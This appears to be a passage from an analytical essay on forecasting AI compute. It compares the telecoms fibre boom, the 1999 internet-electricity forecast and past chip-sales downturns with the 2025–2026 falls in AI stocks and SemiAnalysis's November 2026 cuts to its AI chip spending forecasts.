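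Use and investment could move in different directions because the networks had so much spare capacity. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond described the result as a buyer's market for long-haul capacity. In a later mailing-list message, *Dave Taht's question about all the redundant fiber*, Odlyzko gave his impression that carriers may never have used much of the fibre they laid around 2000, and asked for better data. Better fibre had come on the market, and in at least some cases carriers pulled it through empty conduits left over from the boom, so the trenches and conduits kept their value even when the older fibre did not.

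### The internet and the power grid

In May 1999, while investors were still paying for fibre, Peter Huber and Mark Mills warned in Forbes that the internet would need much more coal. Their article, reprinted in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999), claimed that creating, packaging, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. According to an online introduction to the exchange, the paper behind the article estimated the internet's share of US electricity at 8% in 1998 and predicted it would reach 50% by 2008.

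The forecast started from a doubtful count of devices and a doubtful estimate of the power each one used. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* found that the figures implied two or three hidden devices for each of 100 million desktop computers, but elsewhere Huber and Mills assumed only 7 million routers and web servers. It also noted that the Greening Earth Society, where Mills was science adviser, published their paper. The coal industry funded this group, which is a reason to check the numbers but does not show that they were wrong.

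In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data where they could. His total for the internet's electricity use fell by a factor of about eight, or 0.9 orders of magnitude, and some items had been more than ten times too high. Part of the dispute was over how much of a PC's electricity to attribute to the internet, since companies bought PCs for many reasons and there was no obvious way to divide it.

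The forecast's starting point was much more extreme than its growth rate. A share that rises from 8% to 50% in ten years grows only 20% a year. From a corrected start of 1%, the same growth gives about 6% in 2008. Even 6% was probably too high, since later measurements found no sign of explosive growth in electricity demand, but most of the error came from the starting figure. AI power forecasts are less prone to this mistake because several large data centres have a known capacity and a roughly known number of chips.

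Efficiency then kept electricity demand down for longer than many people expected. In 2020 Masanet and colleagues found that more efficient equipment and data centres had offset most of the effect of growth in computing on electricity use during the 2010s. A forecaster who extrapolated from the growth in computing and ignored efficiency would have badly overestimated electricity use.

Extrapolating from that decade would now cause the opposite error. If chip sales and energy efficiency keep growing at their recent rates of 2.5x and 1.4x a year, power demand from new AI chips will rise about 1.8x a year (2.5/1.4).

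No investment bust followed the forecast by Huber and Mills, so there was no recovery whose timing could be measured, but demand did eventually arrive. Mills estimated that the internet used 295 terawatt-hours a year in 1998, equivalent to a constant 34 GW. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, so they could draw roughly that much power. The comparison is loose, because data centres don't always run at full capacity and Mills also counted PCs in homes and offices. Even so, the forecast seems to have been about 25 years early, which is far too long a wait for anyone who had built a power plant because of it.

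### Three downturns in the chip industry

Chip sales have fallen often enough to test forecasts repeatedly. The table compares forecasts by two industry bodies, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), with later sales of all kinds of chips. The forecasts come from Semiconductor Digest (2000), WSTS (2008) and WSTS (2022). The sales figures come from Mahaffey's *2004 Global Semiconductor Sales Reach $213 Billion* and the SIA's *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009* (2010) and *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023* (2024).

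| Year | Forecast before the downturn | Predicted sales | Actual sales | Error | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | SIA, November 2000 | $249 billion | $139 billion | 79% too high | Record annual sales in 2004 |
| 2009 | WSTS, May 2008 | $283 billion | $226 billion | 25% too high | Monthly sales above the 2008 average by November 2009 |
| 2023 | WSTS, June 2022 | $680 billion | $527 billion | 29% too high | Quarterly sales above the 2022 average by the end of 2023 |

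Before each of the three downturns, the forecasters expected demand for electronics to keep growing and predicted another good year. They were industry insiders, since WSTS assembles its forecasts from its members, which are chip makers. When the SIA published its forecast in 2000, its president cited internet infrastructure as a source of growth, so the telecoms bust hit chip forecasts as well.

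The errors are only 0.1 to 0.25 orders of magnitude, but chip sales grow slowly and did not pass the $249 billion predicted for 2001 until 2007. If the world's AI compute fell equally far short of a forecast and then resumed growing 2.5x a year, it would reach the forecast level less than eight months late. Sales figures also overstate the drop in physical output, because chip prices usually fall in a downturn.

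Forecasters revised their forecasts quickly when sales began to fall, but sometimes by too little or too much. By early 2001 the SIA no longer expected its forecast to be met, because customers were holding too much stock (Semiconductor Digest's *2000 was a banner year for the semiconductor industry, SIA reports*). In November 2008 WSTS cut its forecast for 2009 from 5.8% growth to a 2.2% decline (WSTS autumn release), but the new forecast was still 13% too high. During the slump the SIA overcorrected. Its forecast of $195.6 billion for 2009, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Semicon Industry Group Sees Hope After 2009* (2009), turned out 14% too low. The SIA also expected sales of $221.9 billion in 2011, but the industry sold more than that in 2009.

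The same thing happened, more mildly, after 2001. WSTS (2002) predicted in October of that year that chip sales in 2005 would still be slightly below their 2000 peak, but they passed it in 2004. A forecaster who revises a compute projection during a bust may therefore mistake a one-time drop for a lower growth rate.

Investment in chip-making swings much more than chip sales do. The research firm Gartner expected chip makers' capital spending to fall 47.9% in 2009 (*Worldwide semiconductor industry capital spending will decline by 47.9 percent* (2010)), while sales fell 9%. To see why, suppose a manufacturer replaces 10% of its factory capacity every year and adds another 10% for growth. If it stops expecting growth, it halves its investment, even though its sales haven't fallen. Spending also recovered fast. SEMI, an association of equipment makers, reported that sales of wafer-processing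 equipment rose 149% in 2010.

### How shortages inflate order books

Chip makers' forecasts fail at turning points partly because the companies see orders rather than final demand. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes how small changes in what consumers buy can become large swings in orders further up the supply chain. Procter & Gamble noticed that shop sales of Pampers varied moderately but distributors' orders varied far more.

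Shortages make the swings worse. Suppose a supplier can make 100 chips, its customers need 120, and it divides the chips in proportion to orders. If every customer orders exactly what it needs, each gets 83% of its order. If every customer orders 20% extra, orders total 144 and each gets only 69% of its order, which gives it a reason to exaggerate more next time. Customers can also place the same order with two suppliers and cancel whichever would arrive later.

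If orders reach 180 and the supplier builds enough capacity to fill them, it will have 50% more capacity than customers need. The surplus orders disappear just as the new capacity opens. Customers who stockpiled during the shortage then buy less than they use until the stock is gone, so sales can fall even when final demand is steady. *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification* lists examples from the 1980s and 1990s, including memory chips, Apple computers and Hewlett-Packard printers. Cisco sold networking equipment to carriers during the telecoms boom and later wrote off $2.2 billion of inventory.

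Few studies measure the size of the effect. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* examined 73 shops served by one supplier, covering 3,251 products over 1,370 days. When supplies ran low, shops rushed to stock up, which made the measured swings 6–19% larger. That is much less than anecdotes about electronics suggest. But chip buyers face longer lead times and may lose far more from a missing part, so the effect could well be larger for them.

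Double ordering may already have affected the market for the memory that AI chips need. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron team up to block memory hoarding* (2026) reports that customers overbooked and stockpiled memory during the pandemic, and that memory sales had fallen almost a third by the end of 2022. In February 2026 the Chinese chip maker SMIC warned that buyers were again at risk of overbooking, according to Thairath Online's *Memory Chip Market Enters Crisis Mode Amid Severe Shortage* (2026). Memory makers have since tried to stop hoarding, which should make their order books more reliable.

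A forecaster therefore can't treat a supplier's full order book as proof of demand for compute. The price of renting AI chips is better evidence, because a developer pays for each hour it rents and gains nothing from reserving the same hour twice. Those prices rose in 2026, which suggests the shortage of AI chips was real, even if some orders didn't reflect real demand. But rental prices reflect only current demand, and chip makers have to build for demand several years later.

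### How well does the comparison fit AI?

A Richmond Fed article compares AI investment with the telecoms boom because telecoms made up a larger share of the economy than the dot-com companies did. In both booms, companies built capacity before the revenue arrived, relying on a growth rate that outsiders couldn't check properly. Carriers kept their traffic figures private, as AI developers now do with their training compute, so people can keep citing a growth rate after it has stopped being accurate.

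AI chips lose importance faster than telecoms capacity did. Telecoms companies sold undersea cable capacity on 25-year contracts. Odlyzko argued that such a contract was worth only about three years, because a customer whose traffic doubled every year would by then need eight times the capacity. An AI developer whose compute grows 4x a year needs 64 times as much after three years, so the chips it owns today would then supply less than 2% of its needs.

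Chips also wear out, but the stock would take years to shrink if purchases stopped. If every AI chip lasted five years (an illustrative figure) and the stock had been growing 2.5x a year, most of the installed computing power would be less than a year old when all purchases stopped.

| Years after purchases stop | Share of the original stock still working |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 98% |
| 2 | About 95% |
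| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 5 | 0% |

After a bust, training runs could continue at their existing size for several years with the chips already installed, provided someone paid for electricity and upkeep. The stock of working chips would then collapse, whereas the conduits laid during the telecoms boom were still useful when better fibre arrived. The closest equivalents to those conduits in AI are data centre buildings and grid connections, which can take longer to obtain than chips and can serve several generations of them.

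Chips may become obsolete more slowly in a bust. An old chip loses value mainly because newer ones do more work for the same money and electricity. If chip makers sell less and cut research, better chips arrive more slowly and old ones stay competitive for longer. Older chips can also hold their value when compute is scarce, as the rise in rental prices in 2026 shows, but a bust would probably end the scarcity.

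Internet traffic could keep growing after 2000 because much of the network was idle, but AI companies have much less spare capacity, so their use of compute couldn't keep doubling for years without new chips. The largest training run has more room to grow because it uses only a small share of the world's computing capacity, and a developer with money could rent chips cheaply from others who no longer needed them.

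Chip spending could also fall sharply while the amount of compute in use kept rising. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and buys 150 more, which takes the stock to 250. If users want only 1.5x growth the following year, they buy 125 units and the stock reaches 375. Chip sales measured in computing power have fallen 17%. A forecaster expecting 2.5x growth again would have predicted sales of 375 units, three times the actual number. If each dollar now buys 1.49x as much compute, spending has fallen 44%, which would be a severe bust for the chip industry even though the stock of compute grew 50%.

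Whether spending falls that far depends partly on who is paying. Telecoms companies went into the crash with enormous debts, while the biggest buyers of AI chips have highly profitable businesses outside AI. Meta, for instance, could cover a shortfall like its recent one from its reserves for years. Such companies can finish the data centres they have started even if lenders refuse to fund more. But they can also stop ordering new ones if their shareholders lose patience, so their profits are much better evidence that current projects will be completed than that a forecast for 2030 will hold.

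Hyperscalers have nonetheless begun to borrow, which is risky because debt can outlast the income from AI chips. A company that borrows for ten years to buy chips that earn good money for five must keep making payments after most of the income has gone. Neoclouds are more exposed to this risk than Meta or Microsoft because they often rely on debt and have no large older business to cover a shortfall.

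OpenAI and Anthropic face another risk because they rent much of their compute and need outside money to keep expanding. If that money stopped, they might not be able to rent enough chips for a record training run. Google and Meta could still pay for one with income from their other businesses.

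## How are forecasts revised after AI stocks fall?

Investors can sell long before companies cut their spending, so forecasters often have to react to a fall in share prices before they know whether a bust will follow. AI stocks fell sharply four times between January 2025 and November 2026, and spending on AI kept growing after the first three falls. During the fourth, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of AI chip spending in 2030 by 40%, but cut its forecast of how much silicon chip makers would ship that year by only 15%.

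### Cause or evidence?

A fall in share prices can lower a compute forecast because it makes raising money more expensive, which can cause companies to build less. It can also be evidence that demand for AI is weaker than people thought, in which case the forecast was too high from the start. Before any of the four falls, Todd (2024) argued in *AI stocks could crash* that a crash would leave less capital for AI, especially for start-ups without revenue, and might also mean that investors now expected AI to spread more slowly.

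The price alone can't tell a forecaster which of these has happened. In the simplest textbook model, a share's price depends on next year's profit, the yearly return that investors demand and the rate at which they expect profits to grow:

price = next year's profit / (required return − growth)

With a profit of $4, a required return of 9% and expected growth of 5%, the share is worth $100. It falls to $80 if investors start to demand a 10% return, or if they instead expect growth of 4%. In the first case, money has become more expensive but expected demand is the same. In the second, investors expect less demand, but the difference is small in the near future, since profits after four years would be about 4% lower than under the old growth rate.

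High interest rates do the most harm to companies that borrow to buy chips. Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion and repays it in equal instalments over five years. At 10% interest, it pays $264 million a year. At 18%, it pays $320 million and has to charge about 21% more for chip time to cover the difference. An 18% rate is realistic for a weak borrower, since CoreWeave's bonds yielded almost that much in late November 2026, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

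The largest buyers are less exposed. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers' capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If they could raise no outside money and did not touch their reserves, they would have to cut capex by 14%. At unchanged prices, they would buy 14% less new compute, which would delay their purchases by about two months if those purchases were growing 2.5x a year.

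In a discussion on Todd's site, a reader argued that a crash would slow AI far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI progress depends on investment that keeps growing exponentially. Todd agreed that AI would slow down if investment fell and stayed low, but thought that shares could crash without much of a fall in investment, because hyperscalers earn most of their money from businesses that don't rise and fall with AI. Past investment has also paid for much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut in capex might take a couple of years to have an effect, and new advances might bring investors back before then. This second point persuaded the reader that a downward spiral was less likely.

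Todd also noted that his first point had weakened since 2024, because companies now borrow more for AI and hyperscalers spend a larger share of their revenue on it. His second point holds better for the world's stock of chips than for any one developer. Anthropic will owe SpaceX $3.1 billion a month once it receives all the computing capacity it has ordered, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after the first contract periods end in early 2027, as Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says 2027 AI Cash Crunch Will Be ‘Nuts’* reports. If Anthropic cancelled, the chips would still exist, but someone else might be using them.

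Share prices are very noisy evidence of demand. Todd points out that crashes often have no obvious trigger, and that a recession or a rise in interest rates could cause one. Nvidia's shares fell about 60% in 2022, yet the computing power of the AI chips sold grew about sixfold the following year. Todd also estimated from option prices in 2024 that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. If that chance stayed the same and each year were independent, the chance of at least one such fall in five years would be 56%. A five-year forecast should therefore already allow for a crash, and a forecaster who cuts the forecast sharply whenever one happens is probably overreacting.

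Forecasters should also weigh rises and falls in share prices equally. Anyone who treats a fall in chip shares as a reason to expect less compute should have expected more when the shares rose, and over most of this period they rose far more than they fell.

Todd thought a 50% fall in AI stocks might add a couple of years to his estimate of the time until transformative AI. That is a large effect, because in the earlier example, where compute grows 4x a year normally and 1.6x a year with flat spending, spending would have to stay flat for three years to put training compute two years behind.

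### Spending kept growing after the first three falls

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a much lower cost. Investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. In early April, new US tariffs caused shares of almost every kind to fall, so that fall is weak evidence about demand for AI in particular.

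Neither fall led to lower spending that year. Figures in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $250 billion on capex in 2024, or $62.5 billion a quarter. In the third quarter of 2025 they spent $113 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during the year. Spending might have grown faster without the two falls, but any effect was too small to prevent rapid growth.

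Omdia raised its chip market forecast in August 2025, seven months after AI stocks fell over DeepSeek. RCR Wireless' *AIDC chip market to hit $286 billion by 2030* (2025) describes the revision as major. Omdia still predicted that efficiency gains, the worry behind the fall in stocks, would slow growth after 2025.

By mid-July 2026 an index of chip shares had fallen almost 18% from its June peak, but was still more than double its level a year earlier. UBS expected hyperscalers' capex to rise 76% to $673 billion in 2026, but only 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028 (Masoni, 2026, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). With price-performance improving 1.49x a year, if chip spending grew 6% a year, purchases of new compute would grow about 1.6x a year, compared with 2.5x a year recently.

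Money appeared to be getting harder to raise. Investors' offers for technology company bonds fell from nearly five times the amount for sale in February to less than twice the amount by July. The Bank for International Settlements had warned in June that disappointing returns could make investors withdraw suddenly and turn the boom into a long bust.

Within two weeks, the hyperscalers had announced higher spending plans. Amazon raised its 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, Alphabet raised its plan from $190 billion to $195–205 billion, and Meta raised the bottom of its range. NDTV Profit reports that part of the fall may have come from a single hedge fund, Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, which sold some of its shares after heavy losses. If so, that part of the fall provides hardly any evidence about demand for compute.

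The four companies' plans for 2026 now totalled $720–745 billion, about 7–11% more than UBS had estimated earlier in the month. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because Microsoft's plan covers its financial year to June 2027. UBS could still be right about 2027 and 2028, but anyone who had cut a 2026 forecast because of the July fall would have had to reverse the cut almost immediately.

| Fall | Likely causes | Spending afterwards | Forecasts |
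|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's low-cost model | Quarterly capex 1.8 times its 2024 average by the third quarter | Omdia raised its chip forecast in August |
| April 2025 | US tariffs | As above | As above |
| July 2026 | High valuations, doubts about returns, forced selling | Amazon and Alphabet raised their 2026 plans | UBS expected a slowdown; TrendForce raised its 2027 forecast in October |
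| October–November 2026 | Negative cash flow, debt, the US midterm elections | 2026 plans almost unchanged in late October | SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts from 2027 onwards |

The three recoveries show that a drop of around 18% in chip shares is not enough by itself to justify a lower forecast for the following year. All three happened during one boom, so they can't show how a longer fall would end.

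### The fall of October and November 2026

The fourth fall began with the hyperscalers' third-quarter results. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined cash shortfall of about $45 billion after capex, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's shares fell 13% and Amazon's 7%, and the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value.

The companies' spending plans hardly changed. According to Fitzgerald, the top of their combined range for 2026 fell from $745 billion to $740 billion because Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion. Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion in the quarter instead of the planned $50 billion. The shortfall reflected a construction delay rather than weaker demand. Microsoft said that companies renting it chips had delivered some capacity late, as UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* reports.

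Microsoft's results also show how badly total capex can track chip purchases. Its capex rose about 30% in a year, but the share spent on short-lived assets, mostly processors and AI chips, went from 50% to 75%. Spending on those assets therefore rose about 95%:

1.30 × 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.95

A forecaster who assumed a fixed share for chips would have missed most of this increase. But the share can't keep rising for long, and it would fall again if Microsoft began a new round of building.

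Debt was a more serious problem. Neoclouds had been under pressure since October because they had borrowed so much to expand, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections added the prospect of tougher regulation. By 25 November the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave against default had reached a record. Investors even sold shares in companies with good news. HPE, which makes AI servers, raised its revenue forecast, but its shares fell 16.3% in a day.

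Borrowers with strong prospects could still raise large sums. In the same month, investors wanted more than the roughly $44 billion of debt offered to fund Nvidia chips and related equipment for SpaceX. But Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, warned that cash would run short in 2027 because companies pay for chips months before they earn anything from them. If the industry spends $1 trillion a year, every three months of delay ties up another $250 billion, so late data centres would make the shortage worse. Daniel Newman, who heads the research firm Futurum, agreed that the problem was real but noted that Musk would benefit if smaller cloud companies failed.

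Meanwhile, customers still wanted more compute than they could get. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave was "largely sold out through 2027" and that its prices for older chips had risen 30–50% in a quarter. Oracle had renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher. These price increases are stronger evidence of demand than CoreWeave's full order book.

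CoreWeave's position suggests that the fall was more of a financing problem than a demand problem, at least for 2027. The company had more customers than it could serve, but its bonds yielded almost 18%. High rents in 2026 are much weaker evidence about demand in 2029.

### SemiAnalysis cuts its forecast

The most detailed revision came on 13 November. SemiAnalysis forecasts AI chip sales by adding up expected shipments to more than 60 customers. SemiAnalysis says another of its models estimates future chip demand from AI companies' revenue. If that revenue grows more slowly than expected, the forecast of chip sales can fall even when no customer has cancelled an order.

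The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026), 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026), and TMTPost's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测* and *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元，降幅高达28%*. The old figures for 2027 and 2029 are calculated from the percentage cuts.

| Year | Old forecast of AI chip spending | New forecast | Change | Change in Nvidia's computing revenue |
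|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About $392 billion | $392 billion | Almost none | Not given |
| 2027 | About $774 billion | $627 billion | −19% | −22% |
| 2028 | $1,040 billion | $758 billion | −28% | −39% |
| 2029 | About $1,350 billion | $796 billion | −41% | −56% |
| 2030 | $1,531 billion | $923 billion | −40% | −66% |

The cuts get larger for each later year until 2029, as we would expect if companies have already committed most of the money for the next year or so. SemiAnalysis had expected total spending to grow about 51% a year between 2026 and 2029, and now expects 27%. For 2030, the old and new growth rates are similar, at about 13% and 16%. The cut for Nvidia keeps growing after 2029 because SemiAnalysis also expects more competition.

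SemiAnalysis gave three reasons and put more weight on the first two:

1. Leading AI developers added new revenue more slowly in the third quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of their chip purchases so that revenue could realistically cover the cost of compute.
2. Lenders and shareholders had become more cautious, especially about projects without a hyperscaler as a customer.
3. The midterm elections delayed 5.8 gigawatts of US data centre capacity that had been due between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

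The first reason is evidence from revenue, rather than share prices, that demand was overestimated. The second is the effect of more expensive financing. The third is mostly a separate political shock, although it also made investors more nervous.

The second reason holds even if investors are wrong. SemiAnalysis is still more optimistic than most analysts about how much AI developers will earn. But companies can't build data centres that nobody will finance, so SemiAnalysis has to account for other people's expectations. Its earlier forecast depended heavily on lenders. In July, the SemiAnalysis article *How to Price a GPU Loan* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) forecast that AI debt would pass $7 trillion by 2029.

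The revision came only 11 days after the previous version, which was released just before the elections. Newman asked on X whether demand had been "completely nuked" in that time. Ten days earlier, SemiAnalysis had identified more than 9 gigawatts of capacity behind SpaceX's expansion plans, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*. Newman considers plans for 2027 and most of 2028 largely settled. He owns shares in SpaceX and two neoclouds, so he has an interest in the optimistic view, but his objection is fair. The third quarter had ended in September and neoclouds had been struggling since October, so unless the revenue figures became available only in November, some of the cut was probably a late correction.

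### Fewer dollars, but nearly as many chips

Spending in 2030 is 40% below the old forecast, but the silicon area of the AI chips shipped is only 15% lower and the amount of high-bandwidth memory only 12% lower. Most of the cut therefore comes from lower prices:

change in spending = change in silicon area × change in price per unit of area

0.60 ≈ 0.85 × 0.71

SemiAnalysis expects competition to lower Nvidia's profit margins, according to UDN's *SemiAnalysis下修全球AI伺服器資本支出 台、美供應鏈同步受衝擊*. It also expects high-bandwidth memory to become cheaper. As Newman reads it, SemiAnalysis cut the expected price of one future Nvidia chip from $191,000 to $118,000.

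For 2028, by contrast, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for memory demand by 30%, slightly more than its forecast for spending. It therefore expects fewer chips to be sold than it did before, not just lower prices.

The effect on compute in 2030 depends on which of these figures a forecaster uses. If purchases of new compute grow 2.5x a year, each cut corresponds to a different delay:

| Measure, 2030 | Cut | Delay in new compute |
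|---|---|---|
| Spending | 40% | 7 months |
| Power use of the chips | 34% | 5 months |
| Silicon area | 15% | 2 months |

The spending figure overstates the loss of compute because cheaper chips offset part of the cut in spending, while the area figure may understate the loss. According to 456X Semi-AI, 60% of the cut in power comes from assuming that future chips will draw less electricity than SemiAnalysis had expected. If those chips do the same amount of computation per watt, they will also be slower, and the delay will be closer to five months. If they are more efficient, the delay will be closer to two months.

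All of this depends on a steep fall in prices. SemiAnalysis now expects silicon area to grow 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, while spending grows only 21% and 5%. For that to happen, the price per unit of area would have to fall by a third each year. If it fell by only 20% a year and buyers spent the same amount, they would get about 30% less silicon in 2029 than SemiAnalysis expects. Part of the price fall may come from how area is counted, because the total includes supporting dies that can be cheaper to make than the main processor.

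Percentage cuts to a forecast are also easy to misread as falls in spending from one year to the next. SemiAnalysis expects spending to grow every year, from $627 billion in 2027 to $923 billion in 2030. UDN's *SemiAnalysis示警 AI基建潮降溫...牽動台鏈* describes the cuts of 28%, 41% and 40% as year-on-year falls, which would leave only about $160 billion of spending in 2030.

### Forecasters still disagree about 2027

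In October, before the SemiAnalysis cut, the research firm TrendForce raised its forecast of 2027 capex growth at nine large American and Chinese companies from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Their combined capex would rise from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

| Forecast | What it counts | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
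|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July 2026 | Hyperscalers' capex | 25% | 6% |
| TrendForce, October 2026 | Capex of nine companies | 60% | Not given |
| SemiAnalysis, before 13 November 2026 | Spending on AI chips | About 97% | 37% |
| SemiAnalysis, 13 November 2026 | Spending on AI chips | 60% | 21% |

TrendForce raised its forecast and SemiAnalysis cut its own, and both ended up expecting growth of 60% in 2027. This is partly a coincidence, because the two firms count different things, but the direction of a revision is clearly a poor guide to how optimistic a forecast is. Even after its cut, SemiAnalysis expects spending on AI chips to grow 1.9x between 2026 and 2028, whereas in July UBS expected total capex to grow only 1.3x.

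SemiAnalysis's new forecast for 2030 is 3.2 times the $286 billion that Omdia predicted in August 2025. The $608 billion that SemiAnalysis cut from its 2030 forecast is more than twice Omdia's entire forecast. The two firms define AI chips differently, but probably not differently enough to explain a threefold gap. A forecaster who had kept Omdia's 2025 estimate would still need to raise it after the November fall.

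Companies also plan to invest more in 2027. Alphabet's finance chief told analysts in October that its capex would increase significantly, and promised details with the next results. UDN puts the figure above $300 billion, compared with about $200 billion in 2026, but her quoted remarks don't include a number. SpaceX plans to invest $278 billion, up from $88.1 billion in 2026.

These plans are better evidence of future spending for some companies than for others. Alphabet's capex was only $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in during the third quarter, so it could probably pay for most of a larger budget itself. SpaceX would have to more than triple its investment in a year when its chief executive expects cash to be scarce. Both companies made their plans before AI stocks fell in late November, and neither has to keep to them.

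### What the revisions mean for training runs

In these revisions, UBS and TrendForce forecast capex and SemiAnalysis forecasts chips, but none of them forecasts training compute. A fall in total capex or chips could reduce the largest training runs by more or less than the average run, depending on which companies get fewer chips.

SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to account for two-thirds of the lost silicon area. It did not lower its forecasts for unit shipments of Broadcom's chips, including those made with Google, or of Amazon's Trainium chips in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia sells more of its chips to small neoclouds, which have had the most trouble borrowing. A developer that trains on Google's or Amazon's chips may therefore lose less compute than the totals suggest, while one that rents from a financially weak neocloud may lose much more.

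The slowdown in developers' revenue growth is a greater threat to record training runs, because it directly limits what developers can buy. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. If investors insist that this ratio stay constant, the earlier calculation applies, and training compute would grow 4.5x a year if revenue tripled each year but only 3x if it doubled. After three years at the slower rate, the largest run would be 70% smaller than at the faster one, a shortfall equal to about ten months of growth at 4.5x a year.

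Forecasts based on past training runs would not show a slowdown for some time. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, still shows training compute growing 5x a year, but that rate describes runs that developers paid for before AI stocks fell. Because developers now disclose little about their training runs, a slowdown would probably appear first in their revenue and chip orders.
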